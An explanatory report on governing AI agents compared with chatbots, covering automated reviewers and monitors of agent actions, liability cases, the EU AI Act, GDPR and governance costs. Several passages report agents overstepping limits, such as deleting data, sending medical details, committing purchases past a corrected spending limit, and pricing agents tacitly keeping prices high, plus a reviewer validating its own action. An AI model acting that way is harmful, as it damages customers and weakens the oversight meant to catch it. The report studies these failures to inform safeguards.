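Some harm can't be undone. The shop can restore a deleted record from a copy, but it can't take back a customer's medical details once they have been sent to a stranger. Actions like that need a check beforehand, even if they cost no money.

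### Letting a model do the reviewing

A model can check all 5,000 actions. In Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and the reviewer's rate stayed the same in long sessions. Anthropic made this reviewer the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. The reviewer blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and the agent then tries another way or asks the user.

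Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no real project to protect. Its article gives no rate for harmless commands that the reviewer blocked by mistake. Anthropic reports that among real sessions flagged for a safety review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily. For clearly dangerous commands, automated review is probably better than a busy person who clicks through prompts.

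Subtler problems are harder for models too. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models records of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, and asked them to identify that decision. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1, and a tool that organised the evidence raised the best score only to 0.52.

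The reviewing model may also make the same mistakes as the agent, since models' errors are often related. Shi and DiFranzo add that a system may explain and validate its own action. Of the 63 papers and documents they examined, only 4 made clear how independent the checking was.

Two very different models can still miss the same problem if they read the same incomplete information. Any model or person checking the refund against a summary that omits the replacement lamp will approve it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that avoids this by tracking which data went into each file and ignoring the agent's own account. When the monitor could block actions, one agent did something forbidden in 5% of test runs, down from 43%.

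Adding a person after the automated check may not catch much of what the check misses. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone. To add much, the person would need to see fewer requests and have better information about them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

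The company in the example could have a model screen all 5,000 actions and send the riskiest 100 to a person, who would need a little over three hours to review them at two minutes each. That person could use part of the remaining time to check 50 of the other 4,900, chosen at random. Without this check, the company would not learn what the model had let through.

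## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, or sends a customer's medical details to a warehouse, the customer will usually have a claim against the shop that deployed the agent. It is much less certain whether the shop can pass the cost on to the companies that supplied the agent, or what happens when the other party to a deal is also an agent.

Most of the documents written specifically about agents are advice. The binding rules mostly make no distinction between agents and chatbots.

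### The parties behind one refund

The shop probably didn't build its refund agent from scratch. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides the supply chain into six roles, from the model's developer to the end user. The table applies these roles to the refund and adds a seventh party, the owner of any agent that writes to the shop for a customer.

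| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text that passes through the model, if the developer also runs it | The model and its built-in safeguards |
| Platform provider | Activity on the platform where the agent runs | Default permissions, logging and approval features |
| Agent supplier | The agent's design, and its live runs if the contract allows | Instructions, choice of tools, testing |
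| Tool provider, such as the payment company | Requests that reach its own system | Its own limits, delays and undo options |
| The shop, as deployer | Its own records and whatever its suppliers share | Refund rules, permissions, and whether to use the agent at all |
| Customer | The messages and the refund | The facts in the complaint |
| Owner of the customer's agent | That agent's own records | That agent's instructions |

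No party in this table sees everything, and the one that could most easily prevent a failure may not be the one that suffers from it. In the PocketOS case, only Railway could add a 48-hour delay to deletions, while PocketOS could have removed the token from its files. The people who arrived to collect their cars had no contract with either company. They had booked with a rental firm, which had no control over the agent.

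IMDA points out that a company that builds its own agent is both system provider and deployer. It has no supplier to hold responsible, but it can see and change much more of the system than a company that buys one.

IMDA recommends that a company buying an agent use the contract to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. The company should also ask for disclosures about how the agent handles data, and for features such as narrow access keys and logs of every tool call. If the supplier can't provide these, the company can look for another product, build its own or limit what the agent can do. Even a small shop can set limits, for example by letting the agent read tickets but not send money.

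Companies also have to divide responsibility internally. IMDA suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, that product teams build, test and monitor them, and that security teams set minimum protections. In one of its case studies, PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. One named person is accountable for the use case, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team watches for changes in the model, and specialists approve each draft. This is a fairly easy case because a professional reads the agents' text before anyone relies on it. An agent that issues refunds also needs a named person accountable for it, but there may be no specialist to approve each refund.

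### From Air Canada's chatbot to agents

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the same website, the airline did not give this discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay the difference and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

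The tribunal rejected this and held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple because one company ran the chatbot, the customer relied on its answer, and a saved message recorded that answer.

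A California law in effect since January 2026 rules out a version of the airline's argument. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue, for example, that the AI didn't cause the harm at all.

Two US cases raise questions that the Air Canada ruling did not. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of screening software rather than the employers that had rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning a company that acts for another. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claims proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated, and the software isn't an AI agent as defined here. But a supplier that takes over a decision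 from its customers may be directly liable to the people affected.

The other case concerns an agent that acts in somebody else's system. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the customer's own permissions. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage, because permission from the customer was not permission from Amazon, and Perplexity appealed. If that view prevails, an agent that acts across systems will need permission from the owner of each system as well as from whoever it works for.

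None of these cases settles who pays when one company's agent makes a bad purchase from another's.

### One purchase in three settings

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three settings by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share agreed rules, which they may write together or accept from a marketplace. In the third, there is no common authority.

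They give the example of a company that sends an agent to buy server hardware on an online marketplace, with a spending limit of $20,000. The negotiation with the seller's agent takes several days. Partway through, somebody at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the beginning, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, say $15,000.

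Their example belongs to the second setting, but the same purchase could happen in all three.

Suppose first that the buyer and the seller belong to one corporate group, and head office governs both agents. Head office can stop both agents, read both logs and cancel the order in both companies' systems, so it can fix the mistake by correcting a few entries. It could also have tested the agents together and found that the buyer's agent never rechecks its limit.

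On the marketplace, the buyer can still correct its own agent but can't cancel the deal alone. The seller may already have shipped the servers or hired a subcontractor. Neither company can inspect or test the other's agent. A form doesn't fully solve this, because the two companies can read the same field differently. "Authorised" might mean that a manager has approved the purchase, or only that the price is within the agent's limit.

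The marketplace can replace some of the lost controls. It can define such terms, require both agents to confirm the deal in a standard format, and give each side a period to withdraw. It can also keep a shared log in which each company signs the record of its own agent's actions. Reid and colleagues note that a signature proves only that the company has committed to its account of an action, not that the action happened. If the buyer notices the error too late, it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

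In the third setting, the buyer's agent finds a seller on the open internet. The buyer may not know which company is behind the seller's agent, and the seller can't be sure that the buyer's agent is authorized to spend money. Reviews don't help much, because one agent can register under many names and praise itself. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

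| Control | One group governs both agents | Shared marketplace rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the buyer's spending limit | Head office | Buyer | Buyer |
| Stop the seller's agent | Head office | Seller or marketplace | Seller only |
| Read both agents' logs | Head office | Only through a shared log | Nobody |
| Test the agents together | Head office | Only in a joint exercise | Each side can only simulate the other |
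| Confirm who is behind the other agent | Head office already knows | Marketplace, if it checks identities | Often nobody |
| Cancel the deal | Head office | Either side during a withdrawal period, or an arbitrator | Both sides together, or a court |

In all three settings, the buyer still controls its own agent's limit, which is the control that failed here. A fresh check just before the agent commits would have prevented the purchase in each setting. The other controls matter more when the other side makes the mistake or acts dishonestly.

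Companies can also move a transaction from the third setting towards the second. Mastercard launched a payment service for agents in Australia in January 2026. It lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made the purchase. The merchant and the customer now share the card network's rules, even if they have no others in common.

Few companies yet have agents that negotiate with other companies' agents. Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, but Reid and colleagues report that people still represent the suppliers.

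### Advice from Singapore and six security agencies

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann, describes the framework as guidance. It recommends that organisations limit the risks before they deploy an agent, keep people accountable, use technical controls, and prepare users for their part in the work.

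The new version adds risks from having many agents. One is agent sprawl, in which employees create agents faster than anyone can keep track of them, and older agents stop working well with newer ones. Another is conflict between agents. In IMDA's example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent protects revenue by blocking refunds above a certain amount. One agent could then promise a customer a refund that the other blocks. Under the reasoning in the Air Canada case, the shop might well have to keep the promise. IMDA acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far these risks differ in kind from those of a single agent.

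The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simpler options, such as dropping a repetitive process that has little value. IMDA is more permissive about higher-risk uses, as long as people approve the important steps.

A strict reading of the agencies' advice would rule out the refund agent, which handles money and personal details. But in the same guidance the agencies explain how to approve high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go beyond that advice. A shop could reasonably argue that small, capped refunds are low-risk, but would find it harder to argue that complaints mentioning surgery are not sensitive.

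The agencies sort their advice by who can act on it. For instance, developers should build in separate identities and logging, while vendors and operators should monitor agents in use and restrict what they can access. The organisation's policies should define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. System designers or operators, not the agent, should always decide when an action needs human approval.

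Such a policy can settle who inside the company is responsible for an agent, but it can't take away a customer's legal rights. It can also put the blame on the wrong person. IMDA says that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable. That is reasonable for a manager who chose the agent's permissions, but much less so for a reviewer who had ten seconds to check each request.

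Neither document is law, and the agencies warn readers not to treat their guidance as legal advice. But a buyer can write either document into a supplier's contract, and a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what public authorities recommended at the time.

### What the EU AI Act requires after the delay

The EU AI Act is binding and divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A shop that buys a refund agent is a deployer, and if it builds the agent itself, it is also a provider.

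The EU AI Act's heaviest duties depend on what a system is used for, not on whether it can act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit checks, education and the pricing of life and health insurance among the high-risk uses. Customer refunds are not on the Act's list. A chatbot that assesses job applicants could therefore face far stricter rules than an agent that issues refunds.

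The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready.

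Once these duties apply, the provider of a high-risk system will need risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and a design that lets people oversee the system. The deployer will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a problem like PwC's unprofitable deals, which went unnoticed for nine months.

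Other parts of the Act already apply:

- Developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.
- Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
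- Providers and deployers have to support AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus softened this duty, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Companies previously had to ensure that staff knew enough, and now have to take measures such as training.

The shop's supplier must build in a notice that the customer is talking to an AI system, and the shop must train the employees who work with the system. Both duties would also apply to a chatbot. The duty to give notice protects people, so it doesn't seem to apply when a customer's agent talks to the shop's agent and no person reads the exchange.

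Enforcement may also vary between countries. National authorities received their powers in August, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that an authority can use them only once its country has set it up.

A deployer also legally becomes a provider when it puts its own brand on someone else's system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. General-purpose agents are easy to repurpose in this way. A company that buys an office assistant to arrange meetings and then has it rank job applicants could take on a provider's duties for a system whose design it has never seen.

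A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption could be hard to apply to agents, because suppliers often replace an agent's model or add tools, and it isn't obvious which of these changes would count as significant.

### Rules for financial firms and personal data

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. Its rules for senior managers require a firm to make named people responsible for particular areas of its business. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can take action against the manager responsible for that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An insurer whose AI agents wrongly reject claims therefore can't simply reply that no person made the decision.

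Under this approach, someone can be held responsible for an error before anyone works out which model or tool caused it. But it covers only firms the FCA regulates, which wouldn't include most shops. A manager may also struggle to take reasonable steps if the supplier won't reveal how the agent works.

Data protection law applies much more widely. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published a note on agents, and Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* describes a rapidly growing body of such commentary, including from the UK and Spanish authorities. The CNIL's power comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

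The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The shop is the controller of its customers' complaints, and the agent's supplier is usually a processor. If the supplier also uses the complaints to improve its own products, it will probably be a controller for that use and need its own legal basis.

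If the refund agent sends a customer's medical details to the warehouse, the shop can't defend itself by pointing out that no employee chose to send them. It may have to report the breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning about it. The report would require a trace that shows what the agent sent and to whom.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a $40 refund probably doesn't meet that threshold, but refusing an insurance claim might. A company may add a human approver to avoid the restriction, but someone who approves every request without reading it isn't meaningfully making the decision.

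| Instrument | Binding? | Effect on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | No | Suggests limits, named owners and clear supplier contracts |
| Six agencies' guidance | No | Suggests using agents only for low-risk tasks |
| EU AI Act, transparency and literacy | Yes, now | Customers must know it is AI, and staff need training |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably none |
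| FCA rules | Yes, for financial firms | None for an ordinary shop |
| GDPR | Yes, now | Limits on data use, a duty to report breaches, and a contract with the supplier |

### Does existing law leave gaps?

There is a good case that existing law can already assign responsibility for AI agents. Companies have always acted through employees, contractors and machines, and courts have long experience of holding them responsible for the results. Contract law also covers part of the problem. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which dates from 1999 and has been adopted by nearly every state, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The company that bought $15,000 of servers would probably struggle to escape the deal by arguing that nobody had reviewed it.

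The opposing argument is mostly about proof. A person who sues for negligence normally has to show that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. That can be very difficult when the records are spread among several suppliers and even experts disagree about which step caused the harm.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to deal with this. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault led to the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National rules on fault therefore still apply, and they differ between EU countries.

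A revised Product Liability Directive partly fills this gap. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases that are too complex to prove. But it compensates only individuals, and only for injury, property damage and the loss of data they don't use for work, so it wouldn't have helped PocketOS and won't help the shop recover a double refund.

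Sometimes there may be no wrongdoer. Reid and colleagues warn that pricing agents from competing companies could learn to keep prices high by watching each other, without communicating or being told to by their owners. They cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software, though that software wasn't based on language models. Competition law generally forbids agreements to fix prices, but a company that independently matches a rival's price usually breaks no rule. Economists worried about this gap long before AI, but agents could make the behaviour more common. The companies also profit from it, so they have little reason to look for it.

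The two sides are partly answering different questions. A customer with a complaint can usually identify the company that used the agent, and existing law is fairly good at holding that company responsible. Dividing the loss among the businesses behind the agent is harder. Suppose the shop pays its supplier $500 a month, the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, and a faulty update leads to $50,000 of wrong refunds. Even if the shop can prove that the update was to blame, it recovers at most $6,000 and bears the other $44,000, although it couldn't have inspected the update.

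Customers are worse off when nobody can identify the agent's owner, or when the owner is outside their courts' jurisdiction. A new liability rule wouldn't solve that problem without some way to connect agents to real people and companies.

### When checking is expensive, responsibility is hard to hand over

In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue on economic grounds that a company cannot transfer responsibility for the result of a task it outsources. This matters for agents because they make it cheap to combine services from different companies, which might lead businesses to outsource more work.

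The theory depends on verification cost and responsibility transferability. Verification cost is the cost of finding out whether an output is correct, complete and defensible. Responsibility transferability is how far a company can shift responsibility for the output to someone else, whether by contract, by professional rules or in practice. When verification cost is low and companies can shift responsibility, they will tend to buy the task as a separate component. When verification cost is high or responsibility can't be shifted, the company that has to defend the result keeps control of the evidence, the review and the final approval.

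Many jobs contain both kinds of work. A law firm might let an outside agent draft a document but keep control of what it files in court. The shop could buy a service that reads order numbers from complaints, because it can easily check each number against its order database. Whether a loyal customer deserves a refund outside the normal rules is much harder to check, so the shop has more reason to decide that itself.

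Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with examples from five fields, including audit and procurement, but don't test it against data on what companies do. The theory also doesn't imply that verification cost alone decides who is responsible. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answer cheaply against its own website, but the tribunal would presumably have held it responsible even if the check had been expensive. The theory can account for this because responsibility to the customer was hard to transfer, but then much of the explanation comes from the law.

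The idea of "rule debt" is useful even if the wider theory behind it turns out to be wrong. A company traditionally keeps its rules in approval software and official policies, where somebody owns them and changes are recorded. With agents, employees can write rules directly into the agent's instructions. A support manager might tell the refund agent to stop asking regular customers for photos during a busy week. That instruction has no formal owner, no test and no expiry date, and it contradicts the shop's written policy.

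If the instruction is still there six months later and someone exploits it, the shop will have trouble blaming the agent's supplier. The shop may not know that it changed its own refund rules.

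## How much more governance do agents need than chatbots?

An agent almost certainly needs more governance than a chatbot that handles only the conversation in the same job, because the agent can make the chatbot's mistakes and also act on them. Nobody has measured how much more. The amount also depends on what each system is allowed to do and whom it can harm, so some chatbots need more governance than some agents.

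### What to count

A shop could compare the governance burden of its refund chatbot with that of a refund agent in at least six ways, each of which has a weakness.

| Measure | What the shop would count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Controls required | Permissions, rules, approvals and tests | One control takes a minute to set up and another takes months |
| Staff hours | Time spent on approvals, tests and investigations | Hours also fall when reviewers rush |
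| Testing cost | Model use and testers' time for each new version | A cheap test may miss the costly errors |
| Delay | How long refunds wait for checks | An overnight wait may bother nobody |
| Logging volume | Text stored for each task | Most of it may never need reading |
| Losses | Wrong refunds, leaked details and repairs | Low losses may be the result of heavy governance |

The shop would also need to compare the chatbot and the agent on the same unit of work. After the chatbot answers, an employee still has to handle the refund, whereas the agent's task includes getting the money to the customer. Comparing the cost of governing one answer with the cost of governing one refund would make the agent look worse than it is.

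*Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a paper on personal agents, proposes a ratio that helps measure how much governance an agent needs: the human work of using, supervising and taking responsibility for the agent, divided by the human work of doing the task without one. A result of 0 means people do nothing, 1 means the agent saves no work, and anything above 1 means it adds work.

Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to handle a refund by hand. If approving, correcting and investigating the agent's refunds takes an average of two minutes each, the ratio of staff time with the agent to staff time without it is 0.2. With the chatbot, the ratio stays close to 1 because the employee still does the refund. The agent could therefore need several times as much governance as the chatbot and still leave staff with much less to do.

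### NIST's planned controls

The most promising source for a direct comparison is a project at NIST. The agency's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. NIST says the writers of an overlay can select and modify controls, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including a generative AI assistant, a single agent and a system of several agents. Comparing the controls for these three could eventually show what each step adds.

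NIST's planned control overlays can't yet be used to compare agents with chatbots. By 20 October 2026, NIST had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which is neither a chatbot nor an agent. It listed no draft for any of the three uses relevant to this comparison. The decision to plan separate overlays suggests that NIST expects the controls to differ, but it doesn't indicate by how much.

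Even finished overlays would only partly show how much more governance agents need, because they cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A refund agent that applies a bad rule might still satisfy every control in them.

NIST's work on agent identity also suggests, though more weakly, that agents need more governance than chatbots. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues excludes plain language models and models that only look up documents before they answer, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. A chatbot that only answers questions has much less need to prove to a payment provider whom it acts for. But the exclusion only sets the project's scope, and doesn't mean chatbots need no access controls.

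### What surveys and field studies have measured

The best field study of how companies build and run agents is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or pilot use.

The study found that deployed agents involved a lot of governance work. About three-quarters of the systems depended on people to check whether the output was right, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. One team spent months collecting and labelling data for its tests. But the study had no chatbot comparison group. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with any alternative, such as existing software or people doing the job, and 26% said no meaningful alternative existed.

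Only 3% of practitioners ranked governance as their top challenge, while 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability. The 3% figure may understate the burden of governance, because much of the work that makes an agent reliable, such as testing it and having experts check its output, is governance as this report defines it. The respondents were also people who build agents, many of them recruited through events at Berkeley, and a compliance department might have ranked the challenges differently.

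*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives rare figures for the time and money spent evaluating an agent. The system, Hyperscribe, listens to a medical appointment and turns the conversation into updates to the patient's record. Over five months, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours reviewing cases and writing down what a good result would contain. Testing seven versions of the system on 823 cases cost about $25,000 in computing.

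The study prices one clinician's set of criteria at about $29.50, based on 17.7 minutes of work at $100 an hour. At that rate, the 919 hours cost roughly $92,000, nearly four times as much as the computing. Each further version costs about $3,600 to test because the team can reuse the criteria.

It's hard to tell how much of this a chatbot would have avoided. If a chatbot drafted the same notes for a doctor to copy into the record, clinicians would still have to define a good note. Of the 107 user comments, 42 concerned the structured updates to the record, which a chatbot wouldn't make. But some of those were complaints that a treatment plan was too short, which could happen in any text. Hyperscribe also follows a set series of stages, so it is closer to a fixed workflow than to the refund agent.

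The cost of testing can depend more on the method than on the type of system. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a test in which a model plays the customer in 108 scenarios and another model call grades the conversations. A full run took 12 minutes and cost $0.17, compared with an estimated $1,080 for two human evaluators. So a company that pays people to test its chatbot could spend more than one that tests its agent automatically. The refund agent would need a more elaborate test, though, with a working copy of all six systems that testers can reset after every run.

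Mitchell and colleagues write that thorough testing of agents costs substantially more than testing systems that give a single answer, and that most companies can't afford reliable coverage. That is plausible because an agent can take many paths, but they give no figure.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is of text volume. Anthropic's multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to a 2025 Anthropic report cited in Kim and colleagues' study of agent teams. A company that saved everything would need to store far more text for such a system. But the figure is for long research tasks done by several agents, and one agent handling a refund would probably use far fewer tokens.

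The burden can also shrink as models improve and people gain experience. Anthropic found that its own staff stepped in an average of 5.4 times per coding session in August 2025 but 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These staff were expert users of their own product. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were also unusual, since most worked at well-resourced technology companies where the cost of running agents hardly affected supervision.

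No source compares agents with chatbots on delay or losses. Delay may matter less than it seems, because 66% of the deployed agents in Pan's survey could take minutes or longer to respond. The missing task counts again prevent a comparison of losses.

### How connections grow

Each connection between two agents needs to be authorised, tested and recorded. If n agents can all communicate with each other, there are n(n − 1)/2 connections, so ten agents have 45. If the same ten agents communicate only with a separate orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work and collects the results, there are ten connections.

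| Agents | Pairs, if all can communicate | Links, if all report to one orchestrator | Possible routes through three different agents, if all can communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 60 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 720 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 | 6,840 |

An eleventh agent adds ten pairs in the first arrangement and one link in the second. The last column matters for attribution because an investigator may have to work out which route a mistake took. If it also matters which agent may give instructions to which, each pair requires two decisions, one for each direction, so ten agents require 90 decisions.

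How the agents are arranged therefore matters as much as how many there are. Twenty agents that connect only to an orchestrator have fewer connections than ten that can all communicate with each other.

An orchestrator has its own drawbacks. Every result passes through it, so it has access to all the information and can spread a mistake to every agent in two steps. An attacker who takes it over can give orders to the whole group. The diagram may also leave out unplanned handoffs, such as those through a shared calendar.

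The counts overstate the work when one rule covers many connections. A company could require the same form for all 45 pairs, or block the pairs that have no reason to communicate. The shop's three agents could work in a line, from support to refunds to accounts, with two links instead of three. Splitting the job also needn't add permissions. If only one of the three agents can use each of the six systems, the shop still grants access six times, as it would for a single agent.

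Experiments provide little evidence about large groups. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns agent teams took rose with roughly the 1.7th power of team size. On their fitted curve, going from two agents to four multiplies the turns by about 2.75. But the arrangement again made a large difference, as three agents that debated took more than twice as many turns as three that worked independently.

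A debating team and a team with an orchestrator took about the same number of turns. This doesn't contradict the table, because the teams were small. Three debating agents form three pairs, and an orchestrator with three workers has three links. The two designs would differ only in larger groups, which the experiment didn't test. Turns are also only a rough guide to governance, since a company may need to check some carefully and can ignore many others.

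### Agentic technical debt and the stochastic tax

"Technical debt" is a programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) extend the idea to agents in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* and distinguish it from a second cost.

Agentic technical debt is the liability that builds up when a company patches together an agent's instructions, tools, memory and rules faster than it can test and document them. Suppose the shop hurriedly connects its agent to an old warehouse system and nobody records how the connection works. Refunds go through without trouble, but when the shop wants to change its returns form a year later, someone has to find out what the agent depends on.

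The stochastic tax is the recurring cost of keeping an agent's stochastic, or partly random, behaviour within acceptable limits. The shop pays it every month when it tests sample runs, reviews the refunds that the agent passes to a person, and retests everything after its supplier updates the model.

A company can remove debt by cleaning up the system. The tax can fall too, but Hydari and colleagues argue that it won't reach zero with current agents, because the same request can lead to different steps on different days. Debt also increases the tax. For example, an agent with contradictory instructions will fail and retry more often.

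They propose to measure the tax by adding up eight costs over a period and dividing by the number of tasks completed:

tax per task = (evaluation + monitoring + retries + escalation + retesting after changes + delay + model use + security) / completed tasks.

The paper measures neither the debt nor the tax. Its only real case, for which it gives no costs, is an insurance company's workflow that one of the researchers observed. Separate agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another, so each added delay, and a change to one could mean retesting the whole chain.

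*Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) simulates an agent that processes invoices. With low debt, the stochastic tax is $1.81 per invoice at 1,000 invoices a month. At 10,000 it falls to $0.75, because the fixed costs are spread over more invoices, though the monthly total rises from $1,810 to $7,520. With high debt, the tax is $2.63 per invoice at the lower volume and $1.08 at the higher. Even with no debt, it is $0.69 per invoice at the higher volume.

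These numbers are illustrative. The tax stays above zero because the researchers gave the system running costs that don't depend on debt, and it rises with debt because they assumed it would.

Their model does include a scale for autonomy, from giving advice to acting directly, so it can compare a chatbot that gives advice, uses one source and works in one step with an agent that acts directly, uses six systems and takes six steps. If the amount of work and all other settings are the same, the researchers' parameters make the agent's costs between 27% and 84% higher, depending on the category. They chose these parameters for a demonstration, so the result doesn't measure the true difference, but a company with both kinds of system could use its own figures instead.

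Chatbots probably need ongoing governance too. Their answers vary, and their owners have to test them, monitor them and retest after each update. Agents add to this existing work.

### Can a chatbot need more governance than an agent?

A chatbot can need more governance than an agent if it reaches more people or gives advice on something more serious. If a public chatbot answers questions about welfare benefits for a million people, and one in a thousand of them acts on a wrong answer, 1,000 people may lose money. An agent that books meeting rooms for an office of 50 can't do comparable harm, however independently it works.

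Official rules and company practice both take account of how a system is used. The EU's strictest duties depend on a system's purpose. In Pan's survey, 52% of deployed agents served a company's own employees. Teams told interviewers that they started with employees because mistakes did less damage and someone was on hand to catch them.

Not every agent needs more governance than every chatbot, but the claim that agents need more is much stronger when the job and the users stay the same. If a shop gives its refund chatbot the tools to pay refunds, the chatbot can still misstate the policy, so the shop has to govern the payments as well as the answers. Governing the answers may become slightly easier, because a system that can look up the actual order will probably give fewer wrong answers about it.

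### Do stakes explain the burden better than autonomy?

Anthropic has some evidence that risk and autonomy are separate. It had Claude rate the tool calls in its February study from 1 to 10 on each, then grouped similar calls.

| Activity | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending reminders about meetings | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 7.7 | 2.2 |
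| Showing a patient's medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

A company would be foolish to spend more on governing the meeting reminders than the medical records just because the reminders involve more autonomy. The exact scores may be off, since a risk of 2.2 for autonomous trading seems low. Anthropic couldn't tell which of these actions were real and which were simulated.

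Guidance for companies also ties controls to risk. Reid and colleagues point out that the same kind of failure can justify very different controls in two deployments because it does only minor harm in one of them. Biometric Update reports that NIST's principles for agent identity also apply according to the risk of each agent's transactions.

Permissions also matter. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had an agent that investigated faults in live software. It could read the system and write a report for an engineer, but it couldn't change anything. This restriction removed most of the danger while leaving the agent much of its freedom to investigate.

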